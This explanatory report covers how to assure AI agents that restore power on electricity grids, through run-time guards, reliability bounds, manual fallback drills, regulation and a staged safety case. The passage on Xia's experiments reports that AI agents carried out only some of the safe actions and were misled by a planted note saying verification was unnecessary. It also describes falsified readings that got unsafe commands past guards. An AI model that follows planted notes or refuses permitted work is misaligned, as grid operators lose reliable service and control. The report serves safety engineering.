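Experiments on displays that make the activity of automation visible have had mixed results. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report that such displays helped when the automation controlled individual components, but the same benefit did not appear in a further experiment with automation that carried out procedures. An AI recovery agent is much more like the second kind. A display of how confident an AI is could also work better or worse than these displays, which showed what the automation was doing. If the agent is confident but wrong, an accurate display of its confidence will mislead the engineer.

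None of these experiments tested staffing floors or timed restoration without AI. A staffing floor is a minimum number of people on duty who are qualified to restore service by hand. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five employees once leave and training are included, so a floor of two means employing about ten. A floor ensures that qualified people are present, but not that they have practised.

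A timed restoration better measures how well staff cope without the agent. The utility disconnects the agent from a simulator, presents realistic faults and records how long the staff take to restore service safely. If they finish each of 29 drills within four hours, the utility can claim with 95% confidence that they would meet that limit in at least 90% of similar cases. Five teams doing four drills a year each would complete 29 in about a year and a half, but the result would describe the average team. Testing a single team at that rate would take more than seven years.

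### Proving the fallback first

Under a stricter proposal, a utility could let AI run a system only after showing that staff could run it without AI. Staff would have to keep the service within safe limits for a set period, perhaps 72 hours, with every AI tool switched off. The utility would also have to state which events require it to disconnect the agent, name the person on shift who can do so, and list the maps, alarms and forecasts that staff would lose as a result. When the agent was reconnected, it would start in shadow operation.

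There is a good argument for running this test before the handover, while the engineers who learned the work by hand are still employed. The test is easiest to run then, and their results provide a baseline. Without one, a utility that notices slow manual restoration five years later cannot tell whether skills have declined or the network has become harder to run. The Polish study had a baseline, but a change in patients may have affected its results. A utility could avoid that problem by testing every engineer on simulated faults of equal difficulty before it introduces the agent and every six months afterwards. It could also introduce the agent in one district at a time and use the others for comparison.

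The proof would also go out of date as engineers leave, because new ones may never have restored a feeder without help. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI*, an opinion article from the summer of 2026, suggests asking what an organisation could still do if its AI safety systems were unavailable for thirty days. It recommends rehearsing recovery without AI and describes this and similar habits as costing "very little".

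That is believable for a tabletop discussion, but not for a realistic simulator and ten extra engineers. Practice on the real grid would also lengthen outages. The automatic schemes at the five American utilities avoided about 68,000 customer-minutes of interruption per operation. If a utility restored 20 of its 400 yearly faults by hand for practice and lost the same benefit each time, its customers would spend about 1.4 million more minutes a year without power, and each of ten engineers would still get only two restorations a year.

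Manual practice can cause errors too. If staff mishandle one restoration in twenty and the agent mishandles one in a hundred, those 20 practice runs would produce about one failed restoration a year instead of one every five years. Each failure might be small, but it would affect real customers in order to prepare for an emergency that may never come. This is a strong reason to do most of the practice in a simulator and to limit live practice to mild weather and feeders with spare capacity, but a weaker reason to stop practising. A utility whose staff make that many mistakes on a calm day can hardly count on them in a storm.

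Some work, such as AWS's DNS updates or disconnecting a failing line within milliseconds, has no manual fallback to test. Bainbridge argued that a failure too fast for people to handle needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

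## Limits and guards that reduce what the AI must be trusted to do

An AI recovery agent may be too complex for anyone to prove reliable, and a tired engineer may approve its mistakes. Another option is to put a run-time guard between the agent and the switches. The guard can be a short program with fixed rules, which engineers can check far more thoroughly than a language model. Engineers then mainly need to prove that the guard works, although the agent must still be good enough to restore service.

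### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. In Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, as Crenshaw (2008) describes it, a system switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) adapts the design to small local grids. A neural network proposes each command, a monitor checks it, and a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe takes over when the check fails.

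The check depends on whether a state is *recoverable*, meaning that the simple controller could take over from it and keep the system safe from then on. A state can be safe now but not recoverable, as when a moving car hasn't hit a wall but is too close to stop. The monitor switches to the simple controller if the proposed command could make the system unsafe during the next control period or leave it unrecoverable at the end of that period.

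Feeders A and B can also illustrate a restoration command. The far end of feeder A has been without power for four hours. Feeder B can carry 10 megawatts and now carries 6. The customers without power used 3 megawatts before the fault, but engineers expect them to draw 5 at first after such a long outage.

1. The agent proposes closing R3, so that feeder B supplies the dark customers.
2. The monitor calculates the result before any switch moves. Feeder B would carry 11 megawatts, one more than its limit. A monitor that used the load from before the fault would have calculated 9 and found no problem.
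3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could correct the overload in time. The simple controller can reopen R3 within a minute. If feeder B's protection tolerates 11 megawatts for ten minutes, the state is recoverable and the command can go ahead. If the protection trips within seconds, both feeders would be dark before R3 could reopen, so the monitor blocks the command.
4. The simple controller takes over. Its fixed rule is to leave R3 open and close a different switch, which restores a smaller group of customers who will draw at most 3 megawatts.
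5. The agent regains control once the margins are wide enough that another takeover is unlikely for several control periods. Without this delay, control might keep switching back and forth.

Damare and colleagues prove that a system with this switching rule stays safe indefinitely if it starts in a recoverable state. The check only passes commands that leave the simple controller able to recover the system at the next step. The proof holds however poor the neural network is, but it requires an accurate model of the grid and a simple controller already proved safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace the advance proof of the controller's safety. The backup controller could then be a program that works well but is hard to verify in advance, such as a utility's existing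 optimisation software.

Some guards resemble Simplex but check less. The shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) simulates each proposed action one step ahead and replaces it if any line would exceed its limit. Over 30 runs of up to 200 steps on a small simulated grid, a learned controller lasted 188 steps on average with this shield and 164 without it. Random actions behind a shield lasted only 102 steps. The shield does not check whether the next state is recoverable, so it can approve a series of individually acceptable actions that leads to a state with no good actions left.

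### Multiplying two small probabilities

An operator also needs to know how much a guard improves reliability. The operator can't simply multiply the probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) of two complex channels, because some demands are hard for both. Suppose 2% of demands are hard, and each channel independently fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each has a pfd of 0.01, but they fail together on 0.5% of demands, which is 50 times the 0.01% that multiplication would give.

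Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round this for systems whose second channel is very simple. Their example was the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant. It has a software channel with about 100,000 lines of code and a simpler hard-wired channel, and either can shut the reactor down. For the simple channel, they use the probability that it is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

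1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so this can happen only if the second channel is imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect second channel fails every time the first one does.
4. Imperfection is a fixed property of a design and does not vary between demands. If the two probabilities are known, a failure of the first channel on one demand is no evidence about whether the second is imperfect.

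The chance that both channels fail is at most the first channel's probability of failure on demand times the probability that the second channel is imperfect. If each probability is 0.01, this upper limit is 0.0001.

The bound holds only if the second channel is simple enough for perfection to be plausible, the two channels share almost no equipment, and either one alone can bring the system to a safe state. Perfection also means more than meeting a written specification, which may be wrong.

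A guard on a recovery agent does not quite fit, because it can veto a command but can't restore service itself. Littlewood and Rushby analyse such monitored systems separately. If F is the rate of harmful commands, P the probability that the guard is imperfect, and M the rate of failures from anything the two share, the rate at which harmful commands get through is at most

M + F × P

If an agent proposes a harmful command for 1% of a utility's 400 yearly faults, F is four a year. If P is 0.01 and the agent and its guard share no causes of failure, one harmful command gets through every 25 years on average. That average combines a 99% chance that none ever gets through with a 1% chance that up to four a year do.

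### Doubts that come together

Nobody knows either probability exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them tend to be related. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the engineers understood the problem, and that both probabilities are 0.001 if they did and 0.091 if they didn't. Each probability then averages 0.01, but their product averages about 0.0008, roughly eight times the 0.0001 from multiplying the averages.

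Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C for the probability of a shared misunderstanding or other common-cause failure. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P₁ × P₂

where P₁ is the first channel's pfd and P₂ the probability that the second is imperfect, both assessed without the shared causes. They suggest that a C of 10⁻⁵ is plausible for a well-designed system whose channels share little. An AI agent and a guard that read the same database probably share much more. With C at 0.001, the example gives about 0.0011, and making the guard ten times better lowers this only to about 0.0010.

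Another method, which Littlewood developed with Andrey Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident in each figure of 0.01 can be at least 90% confident in their product, 0.0001, no matter how the doubts are related. But *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, shows that for a claimed pfd of y and a doubt of x, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as x + y − xy, which is about 10% in this example. This worst case assumes that the system always fails if the claim is wrong. A record of successful operation would soon make that assumption implausible.

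Perfection is also hard to establish by testing, because a perfect guard and one with a tiny pfd both pass nearly every test. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, therefore require only that the second channel be "quasi-perfect", with a pfd below some very small number ε. If p is the first channel's pfd and q the probability that the second misses this standard, the bound is

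ε(1 − q) + pq

If p and q are each 0.01 and ε is 0.0001, the result is about 0.0002, twice the original figure. However, this result depends on a claim that tests can support.

### What a proof can cover

*Formal verification* means describing a program and its requirements in precise mathematical terms, then using software to prove that the program as described meets those requirements. The proof covers every case in the description, whereas a test checks one case at a time. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, expects formal verification to suit small, simple programs that monitor or back up more complex ones.

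Engineers can prove that a guard's code never releases a command its rules forbid, whatever the agent proposes. They can also prove that no order of events in a switching sequence connects a live feeder to the damaged section. Six commands can arrive in 720 orders, which a computer can check one by one. But a network with 100 switches has about 10³⁰ combinations of open and closed positions, so the software has to rule out large groups of them at once.

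Small neural networks can also be checked exhaustively. Damare and colleagues describe the safe region with a *barrier certificate*, a function that is negative in every unsafe state and can never fall from positive to negative while the simple controller is in charge. One of their methods trains a network with two hidden layers to act as this function. Each unit either outputs zero or passes its input on, so a solver can search for any state that violates these conditions. If it finds one, the researchers use it for more training. The number of possible on-off patterns can double with each added unit, reaching about a trillion with 40 units, so a large language model is far too big to check this way. The solver verifies only the network that serves as the certificate, not the neural controller that proposes commands. The microgrids for which the researchers obtained certificates had at most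 three energy sources.

A more recent proof covers a guard for a larger grid, but with simpler physics. The guard in *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) applies each proposed command to a model of the grid and releases it only if the model stays connected and within its limits. Rafy proves that no released command can break those limits under three conditions: every command goes through the guard, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the model predicts the result exactly. The proof is a short written argument that has not been checked by a computer.

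Rafy tested the guard on a network with 14 buses and 20 lines. In 500 simulated attacks, a random program that stood in for the AI proposed 421 unsafe commands, and the guard released none. The guard and the test used the same model to decide which commands were unsafe, so this result confirms only that the code follows its rules. The model also leaves out voltage and covers only one command at a time. Each check usually took less than half a millisecond. If engineers had enough realistic cases, they could run the 30,000 tests that support a pfd of 0.0001 in well under a minute.

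The third condition is the weak one. When the true line ratings were 20% lower than those in the model, the guard accepted 30% of unsafe commands. When the measured loads were off by up to 20%, it accepted 5.6%. The code was correct in both cases. According to *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software* (Rushby, 2013), every aircraft incident due to software likewise had its root cause in flawed requirements rather than a coding defect. A proof that the code meets its requirements would not have prevented those incidents.

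Littlewood and Rushby think that an imperfection probability between 0.01 and 0.0001 is credible for well-verified software, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such numbers. There is also little practice to learn from, since Al-Refai and colleagues found limited use of formal verification together with run-time monitoring in all four of the engineering fields they surveyed.

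### Small steps

Engineers can also limit how much the agent may change at once, and how fast. If it must wait five minutes for readings after reconnecting each group of up to 500 customers, a mistake directly affects at most 500 customers instead of 10,000. A cascade could still affect more. But restoring 10,000 customers in groups of 500 takes 95 minutes and adds 475,000 customer-minutes of outage compared with restoring them all at once. If the limit doubles after each successful step, the last group returns after 20 minutes and the added outage falls to 135,000 customer-minutes, but one step then affects 4,000 customers.

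*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for agents, lists staged execution, trial runs, tightly limited permissions and human approval for irreversible actions. It also notes that stricter rules may block harmless actions in unusual cases.

A small step can also test the model that the guard relies on. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) studied requests to let solar plants export more power on a simulated 123-bus feeder. Before approving a request in full, the guard carries out half or a quarter of it and compares the change in voltage with the model's prediction. If the two differ by too much, the guard rejects the rest and refers the request to a person.

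Larger trial steps are more informative, but they carry more risk. In one of Xia's experiments, language models used this guard as a tool. Of the requests the guard approved after a half-size step, 1 in 119 was unsafe, compared with 44 in 135 after a quarter-size step. The quarter-size requests were riskier to begin with, because the guard used the smaller step when the voltage was too close to its limit for the larger one. The smaller change was also harder to distinguish from measurement noise.

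A solar plant can raise its output by half the requested amount, but a switch can't close halfway, so the nearest equivalent in restoration is to reconnect one small section first. This tests whether the commands arrive and the load is as expected, but it may not reveal a fault further along the line.

### Undoing an action

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state after a change goes wrong. It suits software because engineers can keep an exact copy of the old version. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, rollback restored a simulated network, where commands had no physical effects. Energised equipment can't be restored from a saved copy, and reversing a command does not undo what it has already done to the equipment.

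| Command | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Install a new configuration file | Reinstall the old one | Data that the new version has changed |
| Send network traffic by another route | Restore the old route | Lost or delayed messages |
| Let a solar plant export more | Lower its limit | Other plants that tripped on high voltage |
| Close a switch onto a damaged line | Open it again | Burnt equipment or an injured crew |
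| Shut down a power station | Restart it | Hours of lost output |

If R3 closes and feeder B trips, reopening R3 does not bring feeder B back. Somebody has to restore it, and its customers will draw more power than usual at first. Engineers can instead plan a *compensating action*, which limits the harm without restoring the earlier state, such as disconnecting some customers to relieve an overloaded line. Xing and Lin list returning AI agents to an earlier safe state among the unsolved research problems.

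A sensible rule is to give the agent more freedom over commands that it can reverse and to require approval for the rest. Whether a command can be reversed depends on the state of the grid as well as the type of command. Closing a switch onto a sound line with spare capacity is easy to reverse, but closing it onto a fallen line is not.

### Running without the control software

Staged plans add another risk because the agent or its data link may fail partway through. A six-step plan has five intermediate states, and the grid may have to stay in any of them for hours. Engineers should therefore check that the grid can safely remain in each state as well as pass through it.

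Switches help because they stay in position without software. Settings that need constant renewal are more fragile, as the expired server leases in the AWS outage showed. But keeping the last setting can be dangerous. If an agent loads feeder B close to its limit on a mild night and then loses its connection, the morning peak may overload the line. A simple rule in the switch could disconnect the extra customers before the feeder trips. Engineers can test this on a simulator by disconnecting the agent after each step of a plan and letting the simulated day continue.

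### A guard with the same wrong data

A guard that uses the same faulty measurements or records as the agent may approve an unsafe command. Xia tested this with 1,654 requests, all close to the voltage limit. The guard calculated the effect of each request and ran standard checks for bad data.

When an attacker falsified the readings from the solar plants, the guard approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Even without an attacker, it approved 42% when the records listed a plant on the wrong one of the feeder's three phases. Utilities' records often contain mistakes like this. A guard for restoration would be vulnerable to them too, because it also depends on records of which equipment connects to which line.

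Errors like these belong in the shared term M. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the relevant records are wrong and that the guard approves 42% of unsafe commands in those cases. About 2% of all unsafe commands would then get through, however well engineers had verified the code. The real share would probably be lower, because most unsafe commands are further over the limit than those in Xia's test.

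Widening the safety margin to stop 0.5% short of the voltage limit still let the attacker get 71% of unsafe requests approved, and it rejected 51% of the safe ones. Checking requests against independent meter readings worked much better. Xia had the guard read four customer meters, add the predicted rise in voltage to each reading, and reject the request if any total exceeded the limit. Combined with the trial step, this cut unsafe approvals to 3% during the attack and to 12% with the wrong phase records. The guard also rejected 22% of safe requests, though all of these were within 1% of the limit.

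The guard was less effective when Xia fed the same four readings into the software that estimates the state of the whole feeder, because the false data largely outweighed them. With both methods tuned to reject safe requests equally often, the estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests during the attack, compared with 8% for the direct check. When attackers designed their false data around each guard, 20% of unsafe requests got past the direct check with the trial step, and 78% got past the estimator.

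Capable AI agents may catch some of these errors themselves. Xia gave three Claude 5.5 models access to the meters, and the models read them unprompted in at least 89% of cases. The false readings alone led to no violations in 174 unsafe requests, but a planted note saying verification was unnecessary led to three, and wrong phase records led to five. A separate guard that the agents could not bypass cut these eight violations to one. The agents were also cautious, carrying out only 68% to 76% of the safe increases in output, while a simple script that trusted its data and had the same guard carried out 96%.

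### A guard that blocks the right action

Engineers write a guard's rules for particular conditions, and an emergency may not meet them. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instruments went blank. Littlewood and Rushby explain that a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset. The monitor followed its rules, and no part of the system used AI.

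A guard on a damaged grid could also block commands that would help. Rafy's guard releases a command only if the resulting state meets every limit. If two lines are overloaded and a command would relieve one of them, the guard blocks it because the other line would still be overloaded. The guard also limits how many customers the agent may disconnect, but in a severe shortage, exceeding that limit may be the only way to prevent a wider blackout. A better emergency rule might accept any command that reduces the worst violation and creates no new one, though engineers would have to verify that rule separately.

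Wrong records can also stop recovery. When Xia's records showed the wrong position for a set of switches, the bad-data checks detected the inconsistency and the guard rejected every request, including the safe ones. Such errors are likely in a storm, when crews operate switches by hand and update the records later.

Weakening a guard to avoid false alarms can make it miss a real failure. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that supplied them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to prevent false alarms. One of the fuel computers could no longer send commands to the pumps, but the system still classed it as working, so the warning computer ignored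 the separate device.

### No safe state, or no command

A guard works best where stopping is safe. A reactor can shut down, and a utility can often leave a damaged feeder dark for another hour. But stopping isn't safe when a grid's voltage is rising out of control. In the last 38 seconds before the collapse in Spain and Portugal, blocking every command would have let the cascade continue. The Simplex proof doesn't help here either, because it assumes the system starts in a recoverable state, and a serious outage may not begin in one.

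A guard also can't help when the agent fails to act, because there is no command to check. Suppose an agent handles 94% of a utility's 400 yearly faults correctly, proposes a harmful command for 1% and does nothing useful for 5%. A guard blocks nearly all of the four harmful commands. If it also blocks 2% of the correct ones, the fallback must handle about 32 faults a year, compared with 24 failures without the guard. The guard therefore turns nearly all of the dangerous failures into delays and adds about eight more delays. This is usually worthwhile, but only if the fallback can handle the extra work.

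A timer can at least limit the delay. If the guard has approved no command within three minutes, a conventional switching program starts and the control room gets an alarm. Because this program can act without the agent, the arrangement is closer to the two channels at Sizewell B. The program can restore service only after faults that its rules cover, and its commands need checking against the same limits as the agent's.

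## What regulators and auditors ask for before automation is trusted

American grid regulators already have a procedure for approving equipment that switches parts of the high-voltage grid automatically. The owner has to show that the grid would survive if the equipment failed, but the procedure doesn't limit how often it may fail. For an AI recovery agent, it may be easier to show that the grid would survive a failure than to show a low probability of failure on demand (pfd).

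### Approving automatic schemes on the high-voltage grid

A *remedial action scheme* detects a particular condition on the grid and carries out a planned response. Suppose two lines carry the output of several power stations to a city, and neither can carry all of it alone. If one line fails, the scheme cuts generation before the other overloads. NERC's standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), sets out how owners and grid authorities must check such a scheme:

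1. Before the scheme enters service, the owner sends its design and supporting studies to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. The coordinator normally has four months to review them, and the owner must resolve every problem it finds.
2. The studies must show what happens if any one component malfunctions. If the scheme operates by accident, the grid must stay stable, with no cascade and with equipment and voltages within their limits. If a component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still perform as well as the rules require.
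3. Planners repeat this evaluation at least every five years and check for conflicts with other schemes.
4. After each operation, or each failure to operate, the owner normally has 120 days to analyse what happened.
5. The owner tests the scheme at least every six years. A correct operation in service can count as a test.

The analysis in step 4 must determine whether conditions justified the action, whether the scheme responded as designed, whether it helped, and whether it had unwanted effects. The load shedding in Spain and Portugal would have passed on the first two points and failed on the others. NERC's standard doesn't apply in Europe, but an analysis of its four points would have revealed a problem that a count of misoperations would miss.

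The standard sets no target for the pfd, and one test every six years would be far too few to verify one.

Engineers could apply the single-component rule to AI by treating the whole model as one component. They would assume the model issues the worst command its permissions allow and check whether the grid stays stable. They would not need to know how often the model makes mistakes. But the rule covers only one malfunction at a time, so it would not cover false measurements that cause errors in both the model and its guard, or copies of one model that fail at several utilities together.

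Updates are harder to fit into the procedure. An owner needs a new review after changing a scheme's logic, unless the change only corrects an error. Adjusting a threshold, for example from 500 to 450 megawatts, needs no review. These exemptions make sense when engineers can see that the rest of the logic is unchanged. Retraining a model to correct one error may change its other decisions, so an AI agent would probably need a new review after each retraining. If a vendor replaced the model every six months, a four-month review would take up two-thirds of the time between versions.

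The standard has looser requirements for schemes that can't contribute to a cascade or instability, whether they operate by accident or fail to operate. These "limited impact" schemes need testing only every twelve years and are exempt from some single-component requirements. Regulators could likewise ask for less evidence when strict limits on an AI agent's authority keep its errors from spreading.

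The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) made PRC-012-2 binding. The *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* gave the industry 36 months to prepare, so the rules NERC's board adopted in May 2016 did not take effect until January 2021. They cover only the high-voltage grid, not restoration on local feeders.

### Guidance on AI in control rooms

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations discusses AI mainly as an aid to control room operators and creates no legal duties. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and the grid operator PJM each submitted plans to federal regulators in November 2026. These plans concern data centres as customers whose sudden changes in demand can disturb the grid, not AI that operates it.

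In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in six other countries issued more specific guidance on AI in systems that control physical equipment. They advise operators to test AI before deployment, keep people responsible for critical decisions, and make sure equipment can fail safely without the AI. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions.

That warning applies to restoration, because closing a switch can energise a line that a crew is repairing. A utility could probably still use a language model if no switch could close without approval from a guard and clearance from the crew. The model would choose only among the permitted options. The guidance is voluntary and gives no figure for how reliable such a guard should be.

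Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, recommends stricter controls for AI uses with worse consequences. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) write that autonomous protection may need a fallback and a manual mode, while AI that writes customers' energy reports can run with less supervision. The laboratory's *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure in which utilities choose from a catalogue of uses, sorted into four levels of consequence, from low to highest, and three levels of readiness: "ready now", "emerging" and "future state". The workbook treats AI as an assistant to human judgement.

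In the procedure from Jones and colleagues, a utility rates each of its present capabilities from 1 to 5, and they suggest that AI could help to fix broken processes rated 1 or 2. A utility that restores power badly by hand could misapply this advice by adopting a recovery agent. It would have the weakest fallback if the agent failed, so it should probably improve its manual work first.

### European law and the New York inquiry

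The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage risks, document the system, make it keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The provider must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and tell users how accurate the system is, but the Act sets no minimum. For infrastructure systems, the provider can assess its own compliance without an outside body.

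The Act handles updates more flexibly than the NERC standard. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial. A utility and its vendor could use this to agree beforehand on the tests each new version must pass.

It is unclear whether a restoration agent is a safety component under the Act. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and a badly chosen switching action could endanger both. But an explanatory recital describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and "are not necessary in order for the system to function". A vendor might argue that an agent the utility depends on is necessary, and so outside the description. This reading would exempt the agents that most need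 scrutiny, and regulators would probably resist it.

The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A utility planning an installation in December 2026 therefore has to check both the original text and the amended timetable.

New York's regulators are at an earlier stage, finding out where utilities use AI. In September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry, which Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls an audit, though the order reported no findings. The order gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI and disclose their policies, which the commission will compare with common governance frameworks. The commission's concerns included "functional brittleness" and invented answers. According to The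 News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI.

The order defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set. An ordinary program that calculates switching plans could fit that definition, so the question about model type matters. To judge dependence on these systems, the commission would also need to know what each one may do without approval, how often it has acted or failed to act, and how long restoration would take without it.

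| Instrument | Legally binding? | Main proof required | Target for pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC standard PRC-012-2 | Yes, on the high-voltage grid | The grid survives one component failure; regular tests | None |
| NERC white paper, 2024 | No | None | None |
| CISA and partners, 2025 | No | Testing, human oversight and safe failure | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes, once its high-risk duties apply | Risk management, documents, logs and declared accuracy | None |
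| New York order | Yes, for the state's utilities | A list of AI uses and policies | None |
| Jones and colleagues' workbook | No | A self-assessment by consequence and readiness | None |

A utility could satisfy every row of the table without knowing how often its agent fails. A regulator could require the utility to choose a target for the failure rate, justify it and report its results, which would at least show the public how much evidence exists. A fixed target would be a problem because a regional operator with 12 major events a year would have too few to show that it met a demanding one.

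### A precedent from the F-16

The US Air Force lets software take control of an aircraft in an emergency. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, flies the aircraft away from the ground when the pilot has lost consciousness or has not noticed the danger. The system uses conventional software, not AI. It continuously calculates an escape path and compares it with a stored terrain map. At the last moment, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

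The developers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to avoid collisions. It therefore waits until a pilot who was flying low on purpose would already have pulled up. If collision avoidance had come first, the system could have acted earlier and prevented more crashes, but it would also have interrupted normal flying, and pilots might have switched it off.

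A recovery agent could follow a similar ranking: first, never endanger people or spread the outage; second, never obstruct crews or operators; third, restore service. A utility that measured only customers restored per minute would be prioritizing restoration over the other two requirements.

Test pilots flew toward real terrain to trigger the system and watch the whole sequence from warning to recovery. In service, the system rescued a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. By 2019, its developers credited it with saving at least seven aircraft.

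Those rescues show that the system works, but seven successes would only bound its probability of failure on demand below about 35%, and a list of rescues leaves out any crashes the system should have prevented. The case for trusting it rests much more on its narrow task and its flight tests.

This kind of proof is harder to get for power grids than for aircraft. A recovery agent chooses among many combinations of switches, while the F-16 system has one basic manoeuvre. Every local network also has its own layout, so test results don't carry over as well as they do between F-16s of the same model, where they apply fairly well. Crews and customers change a grid every day, but the mountains an aircraft must avoid stay as mapped. Testers can fly an aircraft toward a hill with a safety margin, but they can't black out a city to test whether an agent restores power.

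Waiting is usually safer on a grid than in a diving aircraft, where an unconscious pilot has only seconds to live. A utility can usually let its agent stop and call a person.

### How a safety case works

A safety case breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims, supports each with evidence and states the assumptions behind them. Pan and colleagues propose a version for AI that they call a reliability case. It needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope, documented evidence and a list of the changes that require fresh evidence.

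A compliance checklist can confirm that a utility held a drill, but a safety case must also include an argument for why that drill, with those faults and those staff, is enough to support the claim. An outside reviewer can then challenge that specific argument.

People can write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years. A utility with a long record of successful small restorations could make the same mistake about a large one. The reviewer should therefore not report to the manager who wants the AI agent in service, and should be able to see the agent's failures as well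 as the summary.

### An illustrative safety case for a local network

The following case is an illustration. The utility, the limits and the stages are invented, and a real utility would have to justify its own. The utility has 400 line faults a year, a recovery agent built on a language model, and a separate guard that checks every command. It makes this claim:

*On the listed feeders and in the stated conditions, the agent and its guard carry out a harmful command on fewer than 1 in 1,000 faults. If the agent can't restore service, staff can do so within four hours.*

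A harmful command is one that endangers a person, energises a damaged line, or cuts off customers who had power. The conditions exclude storms with more than three faults at once, cases where measurements are missing or old, and suspected attacks. The agent must hand over to staff in those cases, and software separate from the agent determines whether the conditions apply.

The claim about harmful commands depends on two figures. If the agent proposes a harmful command on fewer than 1% of faults, and the guard lets through fewer than 10% of those commands, fewer than 0.1% of faults lead to harm. Multiplying these figures doesn't require the agent and the guard to fail independently, because the 10% figure covers only harmful commands the agent has already proposed.

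If the AI handles 299 faults without proposing a harmful command, the zero-failure rule supports the claim that it proposes one in at most 1% of faults, at 95% confidence. If the guard blocks 29 harmful commands in a row, the same rule supports the claim that it misses at most 10% of them, also at 95% confidence. Together, the two results support the claim that a harmful command gets past the guard in at most 0.1% of faults, at 90% confidence.

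But the 29 commands must resemble the agent's real mistakes. If engineers test the guard only with obvious overloads, it may block them all and still approve an unsafe command that looks safe only because a network record is wrong. The test set should therefore include false readings, wrong records and crews in unexpected places, and it should be much larger than 29, since these cases take few resources to run.

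The agent gains authority in four stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on | What stops the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Write plans that the control room doesn't see | 299 faults without a harmful plan; one year without a needless plan | A plan that would energise a damaged line or endanger a crew |
| Advice | Show its plan after an engineer has recorded a diagnosis | Engineers catch 59 planted errors in a row and restore service faster | An engineer approves a planted error |
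| Limited action | Operate reversible switches through the guard, for up to 500 customers at a time | 299 real faults without a harmful command; staff pass drills without the agent | A harmful command, or a failed drill |
| Wider authority | Act through the guard on every feeder that the review covers | A successful review each year | The same events, or a major change to the network |

In shadow operation, engineers judge each of the agent's plans using a simulator and what the repair crew later found. They also count the plans that the agent writes when nothing is wrong. If it writes no such plans in a full year, and if such mistakes are independent, engineers can be 95% confident that the average is below three a year. Shadow operation can't show how engineers respond to the agent's advice, so the next stage tests the engineers as well as the software.

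For limited action, the utility starts with feeders that have spare capacity and together see about 100 faults a year, so collecting 299 real demands takes about three years. The agent works under a written procedure of the kind Pan and colleagues recommend, which lists permitted tools, forbidden actions, required checks, and when to stop or ask for help. Software outside the agent enforces these rules, so the agent can't waive them.

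The shift supervisor can disconnect the agent at any stage without giving a reason. After a disconnection, the agent returns to the previous stage while engineers investigate, and the failure stays in the count.

The agent cannot act without a guard at any stage. The claim excludes big storms, so even a perfect record would not justify using the agent in one. The utility would need a separate case for storms, based mostly on evidence from simulation and with engineers ready to take over.

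### Retesting after an update

In this example, a new model is first tested on every recorded fault and a large set of simulated ones. It then runs in shadow mode while the old version remains in control. If it passes, it takes over a few feeders before the rest.

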